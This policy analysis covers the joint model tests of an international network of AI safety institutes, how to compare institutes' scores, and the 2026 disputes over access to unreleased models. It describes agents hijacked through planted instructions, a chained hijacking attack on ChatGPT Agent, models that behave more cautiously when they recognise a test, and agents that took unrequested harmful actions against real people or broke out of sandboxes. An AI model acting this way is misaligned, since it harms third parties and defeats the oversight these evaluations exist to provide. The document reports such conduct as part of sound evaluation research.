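| French | 10% / 14% | 20% / 34% |
| Korean | 9% / 16% | 25% / 28% |
| Farsi | 18% (both judges combined) | 32% (both judges combined) |
| Hindi | 27% / 44% | 25% / 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% / 38% | 45% / 45% |
| Telugu | 35–40% for the two risks together | Slightly higher than for fraud |
| Mandarin | 34% / 45% | 52% / 65% |

Some of these figures do not match the main part of the report, where the larger judge's overall disagreement rate ranges from 15 to 36 per cent, depending on the language, and the smaller judge's from 23 to 41 per cent. For Hindi and Mandarin, the smaller judge's rate is above that range on both risks. The Australian team, which handled Mandarin, seems to have counted responses that human annotators considered impossible to classify, although the agreed formula excluded them. Singapore had sent every team an automatic calculator to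 keep the figures consistent, but some inconsistencies remained.

According to the main report, disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The human annotators recognised this as a crime, but the judges treated the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted that as a failure because the agent had already begun to comply, while some judges passed it.

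The Japanese team did not report how often a judge disagreed with the team's own annotators, but it did compare their pass rates. When the user's request was harmful, the judge passed one of the agents on 58 per cent of the tasks and the annotators passed it on 44 per cent. When the harmful instruction was planted in a file or website, the judge passed the same agent on 29 per cent and the annotators on 58 per cent. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an overall score, so the score can be roughly right even when the judge is wrong about many individual tasks.

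The human verdicts are also imperfect. Annotators could disagree about whether an agent had done harm if it sent a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were quicker than others to call a case unclassifiable. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing before the test on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task.

For the cyber tests, UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 hacking tasks that proved much easier. The three institutes started from the same settings, then each varied different ones to find out which affect the score. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

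The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68 per cent of its attempts on InterCode and 11 per cent on Cybench. Rewording the prompt or taking away one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process or produce in one attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no additional successes. Ten attempts at each task gave hardly more certainty than five.

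Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F was barely affected. The report's closing recommendations appear to have swapped the two models by mistake.

These results could save other evaluators some computing time, but they come from two fairly weak models. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model might benefit from the extra tokens.

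The analysts also looked for failures with causes other than the model. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts on InterCode and 40 per cent of Model F's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. A foreign institute that received only the success rates would have taken such failures as evidence of the model's limits.

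### Who designed the tests and who ran them

The exercises could increase the Network's ability to complete reviews if they taught more institutes to run a test from start to finish. Adan and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the published reports by coding the role of every institute in every exercise. This gave 29 records, ten each for the pilot and the language exercise and nine for the agent exercise.

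Their analysis separates two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Some institutes set the overall rules, such as which harms count and what instructions the judge gets, while others contribute tasks or translations within those rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the resources needed to run the test, including computing power, data, money and access to the model. An institute can have considerable design authority without any infrastructure authority. Kenyan staff chose the risks reflected in Kenya's phishing tasks, but their institute would have needed computing power and model access to repeat the test with a new model.

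The table summarises the roles Adan and colleagues found. The pilot report names only the three leaders of that exercise, so the other seven roles are unknown.

| Institute | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Helped analyse cyber results | Absent |
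| Japan | Unknown | Co-led, ran models | Translation, marking, analysis |
| Australia | Unknown | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |
| France | Unknown | Supplied a cyber benchmark, marked French | Supplied tasks, ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Unknown | Translation, marking, analysis | Ran its own tests |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Discussion, cyber analysis | Ran cyber tests |
| Canada | Unknown | Translation, marking, analysis | Translation, marking, analysis |
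| Kenya | Unknown | Marking, analysis | Wrote ten tasks; translation, marking, analysis |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom did so all three times. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Because Canada is rich, Adan and colleagues conclude that national income cannot fully explain who runs the tests.

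Kenya's role in the design grew. It marked and analysed Kiswahili responses in the language exercise, and for the agent exercise it also wrote tasks and tools. Four non-lead institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, and only Kenya among them did not run a model. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them by its own rules.

It is unclear from the records whether the institutes chose these roles or had them imposed. Kenya and Canada may have been happy to specialise in languages and leave the computing to Singapore. That would be sensible, since a single team can run a test in nine languages but will rarely be able to read the answers in all of them. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of the others, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. Canada's entry for the agent exercise, for example, omits the work on Telugu that Seah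 and colleagues credit to it.

Adan and colleagues also suggest a link between control and quality, arguing that the automated judges did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over the tests. The evidence is mixed. Kiswahili fits the pattern, as does Telugu, which Canada handled. Hindi does not, because it was the responsibility of Singapore, which had the most control. Nor does Japanese, which had the highest rate of disagreement in the earlier exercise even though Japan co-led that exercise and ran tests itself. Adan and colleagues accept that the records cannot prove that the division of control caused the judges' errors.

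More encouragingly, their records show that the number of institutes known to have run models rose from three in the pilot to four in the language exercise and six in the agent exercise, though they do not emphasise this. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office first appear as testers in July 2025. They may already have had the skill, and running variations on someone else's test is easier than planning a new one. Still, more institutes had some practice by the end. Adan and colleagues would extend that practice to all participants by giving each of them direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the exercise.

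### American participation and the lack of a fourth exercise

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues had found none by October 2026. The AI Security Institute announced no new joint test when it reported on the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The members may have tested models together in private, but their latest public results come from an exercise in July 2025, and developers have since released far more capable agents.

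The American role shrank with each exercise. In the pilot, US AISI was one of three leaders, and it alone ran the test in fourteen languages. In the language exercise, it contributed only to the analysis of the cyber results, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* does not list it as a participant. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, although the other institutes used CAISI's published version of Cybench.

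The United States did not leave the Network, although this looks like a withdrawal from joint testing. The UK government named it as a member after the San Diego meeting of December 2025, and UK AISI did so again in July 2026. The meeting's location is weak evidence of American commitment, because it took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and the UK government did not name a host in its announcement. The review of Kimi K3 that CAISI published with UK AISI in July 2026, a year after the agent exercise, is better evidence. The United States was evidently still willing to test models with one partner. Until the members publish another exercise, it is impossible to tell whether the United States has stopped testing with the whole Network.

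## Making one institute's result comparable with another's

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes have both tested the new model's hacking skills, and the Canadians report that it solved 62 per cent of their tasks while the Japanese report 50 per cent. Before the Japanese government relies on a Canadian score, it needs to know whether the gap comes from a mistake, different methods or chance.

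### Why two competent institutes get different scores

The institutes may have tested slightly different models under the same name. A developer can change a model between the early version it lends to testers and the public release. After release, several companies may host the model and run it differently. One host may accept only shorter texts, while another may store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, a technique called quantisation. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that such differences can substantially change what a model can do. Faults in the hosting software can also weaken the model in ways that are hard to detect from the average score. The guidance suggests comparing a small first run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

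Different safeguard settings can produce a large gap between two institutes' scores even if neither institute made an error. If the Canadians tested the model with its safeguards off and the Japanese left them on, refusals caused by the safeguards would count as failures only in the Japanese test. The Canadian score would be better evidence of the model's underlying ability, while the Japanese score would be better evidence of what an ordinary user could get from it.

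Differences in prompts, tools and token budgets also affect the score, though a larger budget hardly helped the two fairly weak models in the Network's agent exercise. Many models also have a "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. More effort generally improves the score but costs more, and some institutes will have to economise. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that testing several agents on ExploitBench, the browser test used on Kimi K3, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

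The number of attempts and the scoring rule can matter even more. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five scores 20 per cent if the institute reports the average over all attempts. If a single success in ten independent attempts is enough to pass, the model's probability of passing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If it must succeed in most of the ten attempts, the probability is below 1 per cent. An average describes typical performance, but an institute worried about an attacker who will keep trying would have good reason to count a single success.

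Results can vary by chance even when the settings are identical. A model's output can change between runs at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, partly because the host processes requests in batches. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents frequently got different results on the same task under the same conditions. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they point out that an average does not show the pattern of failure. Of two agents with a 70 per cent success rate, one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run.

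Institutes' results may also differ because they show their automated judges different evidence. In a test with 11 prompts of a Google plugin for coding agents, Google's judge read only the agents' final answers and failed three runs that had met the criteria, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* (2026). An agent might, for example, check a command before running it, as the criteria required, but leave the check out of its answer. A judge with the log of the agent's actions could have given it credit.

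Google traced another problem to the software around the model, which had started a document search before the model received the instructions for it.

### What Inspect and Moonshot settle

Shared software removes some of these differences. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send tasks to the model, handle errors and record the results. Both include many public benchmarks. The Network's members recommend such software because evaluators who write their own may introduce mistakes, and because shared tools make a test easier for others to repeat.

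If Canada's institute sends its Inspect code and settings to Japan's, the Japanese institute can run the same tasks with the same prompts, tools and scoring rule. Its score may still differ if it uses another host, receives a version of the model with its safeguards on or installs a newer version of the test. To prevent mismatched test versions, the members advise evaluators to number every version of a test and record the exact state of the code behind each result.

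Inspect leaves the main decisions to its users, who have to choose the number of attempts, the token budget and the judge, and decide whether the tasks are relevant. Two institutes can therefore both use it and still run very different tests. Its logs may help them more than the shared code, because institutes can use the logs to trace a difference between their results to its cause, as the three teams did with Singapore's mathematics score in 2024.

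### What the Network's members have agreed

On 13 February 2026, the members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions. NIST described the agreement as preliminary. According to the AI Security Institute, the members want every evaluation to have a clear objective and some quality checks, even when money is short. They want evaluators to present main findings that non-specialists can understand and to consider how a model performs across languages and cultures. They also want evidence that results are robust and apply outside the test.

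The principle most relevant to sharing is that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. The members added that evaluations should be repeatable "in principle", but a foreign institute could not repeat a test without access to the model and the tasks.

Another principle is that evaluators should estimate performance realistically, which can mean the model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the objective. Two sound tests can therefore produce different scores. If the Canadian team measured best performance and the Japanese team measured performance in expected use, both followed the principle.

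The July guidance gives practical advice on much of this for automated tests. The members want the scoring criteria and graders to stay the same in any comparison. They are more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. The guidance is voluntary, and the table shows how much it leaves to the evaluator.

| Subject | What evaluators should record or do | What they can still choose |
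|---|---|---|
| Model | Record the version, the host and any known details of the hosting | Which host to use |
| Safeguards | State whether they were on or off, and why; describe any attempts to bypass them | Whether to test with them on |
| Elicitation | Record the settings they tried and discarded, the effect of each change and the reason for the final choice | How much effort to spend |
| Attempts | Record the number and the rule for combining the results | The number and the rule |
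| Automated judge | Compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample | The size of the sample and how much disagreement to tolerate |
| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or a similar measure | The statistical method |
| Logs | Keep full records of the model's work and the judge's marking | Who may see them |

Two institutes could follow all this advice and still report 62 and 50 per cent. But if they exchanged their records, they would have a good chance of finding out why.

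The members advise evaluators to divide a benchmark into separate parts so that they do not tune prompts on the tasks they later score, but this could make results harder to compare. Evaluators would use a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The members call these percentages a rule of thumb and recognise that the absolute number of tasks matters more. Cybench has 40 challenges, so the rule would leave only eight to twelve for the final score. The Canadians and Japanese would also score the model on different tasks unless they agreed on the division in advance.

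One question left open in February is whether evaluators should start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. Some do, while others only measure performance on public benchmarks. The members and the companies at the San Diego meeting also failed to agree on how flexible a report template should be. A strict template would make foreign reports easier to compare, but it might not fit very different kinds of test. The leaders who signed the Paris Declaration have promised to publish findings in a standard format, so their institutes will have to compromise.

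By July, individual institutes had published papers on the other three questions, according to the AI Security Institute. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. It advised them to begin with light tests and go further only if those suggest a problem. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model. It recommended measuring how the system reaches a result as well as the result itself, and combining fixed rules, automated judges and human marking. Canada's paper dealt with disclosure. Each paper comes from a single institute, so the members may still disagree about the answers. Their joint guidance also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

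### CAISI's guidance on benchmarks

CAISI released its own guidance, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. CAISI wrote them for outside evaluators and for technical staff at organisations that develop or use AI. The Network built on this draft, so the two documents give similar advice on choosing and running tests.

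The third part of CAISI's draft covers the analysis and reporting of results. CAISI advises evaluators to quantify their uncertainty and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*). It also considers whether to give a model internet access an especially important choice, since the model might look up the answers.

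The Princeton researchers quote two other practices from the draft that would help a foreign institute. CAISI asks evaluators to consider reporting the outcome of each task along with the overall score, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In its July guidance, the Network tells evaluators to keep full logs but does not ask them to publish any.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and that the draft treats them too much as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They use five runs per task in their own work. With repeated runs, the Canadian and Japanese institutes would know how much their scores vary before they start comparing them. But five runs need about five times as much computing as one, and an institute with a small budget might prefer to use that computing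 for more tasks.

### Testing whether two results agree

Laboratories in other fields have long used interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing to learn whether their results agree. Guthrie's *Interlaboratory Comparisons* gives three main uses: estimating random variation across laboratories, finding systematic differences between them, or establishing the value of the thing being measured. Institutes that want to rely on each other's results would be most interested in systematic differences.

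A common measure of agreement is the normalised error:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually about two standard errors, so the range it gives should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Frahm and Wright, in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, describe a value of 1 or less as the most common criterion for accepting a laboratory's result. Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, gives almost the same rule. A value above 1 signals disagreement, because the gap between the results is larger than the stated uncertainties can readily explain.

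To apply the formula to the example, suppose that each institute drew 100 tasks at random from the same large pool and gave the model one attempt at each. The standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). The calculation then goes as follows:

- The Canadian score of 62 per cent has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 0.049, so U₁ is about 0.097.
- The Japanese score of 50 per cent has a standard error of √(0.50 × 0.50/100), or 0.05, so U₂ is 0.10.
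- E is 0.12 / √(0.097² + 0.10²), or about 0.86.

The 12-point gap does not count as disagreement under the formula. If each institute had drawn 400 tasks and obtained the same scores, both uncertainties would be half as large and E would be about 1.7. The institutes would then have good reason to look for the cause of the gap.

A low E is therefore weak evidence of agreement when the tests are small. With 100 tasks each, the scores in the example would have to differ by about 14 points before E passed 1. An institute can also lower E by claiming a larger uncertainty. As Frahm and Wright explain, the main purpose of these comparisons is to show that laboratories have stated their uncertainties correctly. From a high E, the Canadians and Japanese could infer that at least one of them had probably overlooked something, but they could not tell whose score was closer to the truth.

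The uncertainties in the example are probably too small, because they cover only the choice of tasks and the randomness of the model's output, not the prompt or the host. Physical laboratories sometimes understate their uncertainties too. The NIST Consensus Builder (NIST, 2020) is a program that combines results from several laboratories and can allow for more variation than the laboratories have stated. A government with three foreign scores that differ widely could make a similar allowance before using their average.

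Comparisons also depend on how stable the measured object is. Wright, Toman and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer Standard Uncertainty Can Cause Inconclusive Inter-Laboratory Comparisons*, examined cases in which uncertainty about the object passed between laboratories was large enough to prevent a clear verdict. AI institutes can avoid much of this problem with an open model, since they can all download the same file. If the developer hosts the model, the developer could change it between the Canadian test and the Japanese one, so the institutes would have to test at the same time or get the developer to keep one version unchanged.

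### Comparing results on identical tasks

The formula assumes that the institutes drew their tasks independently. If they use the same tasks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, because a task that is hard in Canada's test is usually hard in Japan's too.

NIST's *New Report* on statistical models (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the wider range of similar questions from which that set might have come. When two institutes use identical tasks to check whether their procedures agree, they need to compare benchmark accuracy. Luck in choosing the tasks affects both scores equally, so it should no longer count as uncertainty. The simple standard error in the worked example still includes it, so E will usually be too low and may hide a real difference.

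The institutes should instead make a paired comparison, task by task. Suppose both gave the model one attempt at the same 100 tasks and again recorded 62 and 50 successes. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| Outcome | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both tests | 50 | 30 |
| Solved only in the Canadian test | 12 | 32 |
| Solved only in the Japanese test | 0 | 20 |
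| Solved in neither | 38 | 18 |
| Paired E | About 1.8 | About 0.84 |

To calculate the paired value, the institutes score each task +1 if the model solved it only in the Canadian test, −1 if it solved it only in the Japanese test, and 0 otherwise. They then divide the average score, here 0.12, by twice its standard error.

Whether the gap is likely to be chance depends on the tasks where the two institutes got different outcomes. If the two set-ups were equally effective, each of these tasks should be equally likely to favor either institute. With the large overlap, all 12 favored the same institute, which would happen by chance in about one in 2,000 comparisons. With the small overlap, the split was 32 to 20, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight.

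The overall scores are the same in both cases, so the institutes cannot make this comparison from their published percentages alone. They need each other's results for individual tasks, which is a strong argument for CAISI's suggestion that evaluators report them. If the institutes attempted each task several times, they could compare their success rates on each one in the same way.

### What agreement leaves unproven

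Even if the institutes resolve their differences and both get 62 per cent, they will not have shown that the test measures the danger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in the score. A model might do well on hacking tasks because it has memorised published solutions. Both institutes would then get the same high score and overestimate how well the model could attack an unfamiliar system.

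A test can also measure a real skill that is only a small part of the danger. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour abilities that a machine can easily score. A program can check whether a model has found a hidden flag more easily than whether it would choose a worthwhile target or avoid attracting attention. Two institutes that share a set of automated tasks may therefore agree closely, but only about the part of the danger that is easiest to measure.

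Success in a laboratory also does not necessarily carry over to practical use. Chen and colleagues cite a trial by METR in which software developers took longer to finish their tasks with AI tools, although people had expected the tools to save time. A government that wants to know whether a model would help real attackers may need trials with people, even if two institutes agree closely on the model's own score.

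A model that notices a task looks artificial might refuse a harmful request that it would carry out for a real criminal, which could mislead every institute at once. The members advise evaluators to report any signs in the transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to measure how often that happens.

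A comparison between institutes cannot reveal this error if it affects both scores equally. Suppose that the true value is t, the shared error is b, and each institute also has an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. The scores are then:

x₁ = t + b + e₁

x₂ = t + b + e₂

When the institutes subtract one score from the other, the shared error b cancels out. E can therefore be close to zero however large b is, and a third institute using the same test would not reveal this error.

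A model may behave more cautiously when it recognises a test. The institutes would be more likely to notice this if their tests looked different to the model. The Canadian institute might use realistic company networks, for example, while the Japanese institute used short puzzles with a different style of prompt. If the model behaved much more cautiously in one setting, the institutes might find the reason in the transcripts. But their results would be harder to compare than if they used the same tasks and software, and a model that recognised both tests could still mislead them.

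## Access to unreleased models and sensitive findings

Two institutes can compare results only if both have had access to the model and both are free to discuss what they found. Neither condition is guaranteed for an unreleased model. The developer has to consent to a test and agree on its terms, the institute needs a secure place to run it, and the developer's home government may want to approve it first. The institute also needs permission to share its findings, which it may not get even when the other conditions are met.

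### From the developer's consent to disclosure

Most institutes, though not the EU AI Office, depend on the goodwill of developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that changing this for UK AISI would take legislation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that by August 2026 the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models before release, but that developers can decline to take part.

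A developer that consents must still agree with the institute on which version testers will get, how long they will have it, whether its safeguards will be on, and how much the developer will explain about the system. These terms affect what testers can find. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on someone's behalf. Early access helped the team understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version.

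The team found two previously unknown flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After more analysis, the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A team with less time and less knowledge of the system might have concluded that the flaws were harmless.

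Such a finding is also hard to share. Until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, attackers could have used a detailed report to exploit them. But people in other countries could use the product too, so their governments had an interest in knowing about the flaws.

An institute needs secure facilities to protect the model, the test tasks and the transcripts from outsiders, and to stop the model from getting out. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

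A more serious incident led UK AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, when some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard describes UK AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world, so a developer could reasonably ask how a smaller institute would prevent a similar incident.

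### The access dispute of 2026

The American government can override a developer's wish to share its models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export control directive, an order restricting foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to the company's statement, quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As worded, the ban also covered staff at foreign institutes. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

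Tech Policy Press traces the order to an Amazon researcher who, through the company's chief executive, had told officials about a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months. Fortune (2026) reports that two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit the preview of a new model to government-approved partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

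In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British ministries, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. This comes from a Russian-language account of the newspaper's reporting, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, to approved organisations only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let UK AISI test it before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic declined to comment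 to the Financial Times, but had said the week before that it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad.

UK AISI did get access to OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro that the institute had tested the model before its public release in early September. On 28 September the institute published one of its findings: in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims through software or services they depend on. Two American developers had therefore treated the British institute differently within the same week.

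On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

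The administration said its reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. The official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless the American review of that model had already finished.

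The security argument has some merit, since agents had broken out of test environments several times that summer. But finding such faults is part of UK AISI's job, and the institute could have looked for them at the same time as the Americans. If the American review lasts until release day, UK AISI cannot warn the developer before release. After that, it can use the public version, but with safeguards on unless the developer agrees otherwise.

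The British government played the matter down in public, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the American government and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Narayan, the AI minister, privately lobbied Washington. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to The Straits Times, but Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its early access. When a reporter asked how long it would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

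Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but it may have been longer. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) both attribute Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 to the White House request. If they are right, the White House must have made the request by the start of September. The Financial Times had reported only that some British officials suspected this. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, so the company may have made the decision itself.

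### Access since October

In October, the only public evidence that UK AISI was testing the latest models was Narayan's statement. In December, the institute published more detailed evidence from tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected part of the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports several caveats, including that no human defenders were watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

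The models' safeguards were also disabled. OpenAI's public version has protections against cyber misuse, so UK AISI evidently had access that ordinary customers lack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran the tests without internet access.

It is less certain that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The public version had been out for two weeks when the results appeared, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian account of a Guardian report. A typical run took about 15 hours, so the institute could have completed all 12 runs one after another in about eight days. The tests therefore show that OpenAI was cooperating with the British again, but they don't prove that Britain had regained early access. UK AISI also doesn't appear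 to have published a test of Mythos 5.1.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of the simulated network and published advice alongside the results, telling British organisations to revisit any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. Other governments could read this advice only after the British published it.

### Tests that depend on secrets

Governments also hold information that they will not show to a developer or a foreign institute. UK AISI gave this in 2024 as one reason for states to test models themselves. OpenAI says CAISI has evaluated its models in cyber, chemical, biological and other areas relevant to national security. The public sees little of CAISI's testing in classified settings, but some of its consequences for partners can be inferred from how governments handle secrets.

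Suppose American specialists want to know whether a model could help someone get past the step where amateurs usually fail when making a chemical weapon. Their question would reveal which step that is, and if they typed it into an ordinary version of the model, it would end up on the developer's servers and in its logs. They need the model on a system approved for secret information, so the developer has to install a copy there or agree to a protected connection. Only staff with security clearance can read and mark the answers. The score may be secret too, because a hostile group could use it to choose a model.

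The American government could tell the Japanese government that a model gives serious help with chemical weapons and disclose nothing else. This would be a valuable warning, but the Japanese institute could not check the questions or the marking, repeat the test or compare results task by task, so its government would have to take the finding on trust. The Americans could add results from harmless public questions, as they did for biology in 2024, but those questions would be less closely related to the danger that worried them.

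Some partners would get the details more easily than others. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have long exchanged intelligence as members of the Five Eyes alliance, while the Network's other six members are outside it and would need separate arrangements. A government also normally needs an ally's permission to pass on a secret the ally has shared. Britain, which coordinates the Network, might therefore be unable to tell France or Kenya about an alarming American result it had learned of through intelligence channels.

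### Thurnherr's proposal

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes a provisional scheme for deciding what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the Network. She starts with information that would be useful to share, then asks whether it could contain a company's sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

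If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information by default. A clear yes to either means that they should keep it from the Network for now, although they might still share it with a trusted ally. In the remaining cases, where at least one answer is unclear, they should decide according to their domestic priorities. Applied to the institutes' work, the scheme gives these results:

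| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; research agendas; standards for evaluation and risk management; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of pre-deployment tests, once the model is out; results of tests on released models |
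| Withhold from the Network | Results of pre-deployment tests before release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and other proprietary information |

She gives three reasons for sharing. If institutes agree on methods and standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less to gain from moving to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would also make other governments more willing to cooperate with Britain and the United States. And institutes that receive tools and early research can contribute to the field sooner, without repeating others' work.

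On the other hand, she worries that companies would stop sharing confidential information with an institute that passed it on, particularly where no law requires them to share it. Leaks could help rival states catch up or criminals misuse a model. Detailed evaluation methods are a difficult case because criminals could use the same prompts and tools that testers use to draw out a dangerous ability. Even a test result alone could point a rival towards research it had not thought promising.

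A developer might treat a test result as a commercial secret before release but mind sharing it much less afterward, when customers can try the model themselves. But under Thurnherr's default rule, most Network members would learn about a danger only after their own citizens could use the model. The rule would also prevent the Network from dividing the work of pre-deployment reviews among its members, since they would receive neither the model nor the findings in time. Her exception for trusted allies would still allow joint pre-deployment testing like that done by Britain and the United States in 2024.

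Thurnherr asks what the two institutes have an interest in sharing, so a Kenyan or Japanese official might well reach different conclusions about what should be shared. She also assumes that Britain and the United States are in a similar position because AI companies operate in both, though she warns that either institute could lose its information advantage. In September 2026, Britain was temporarily among the countries waiting for American permission.

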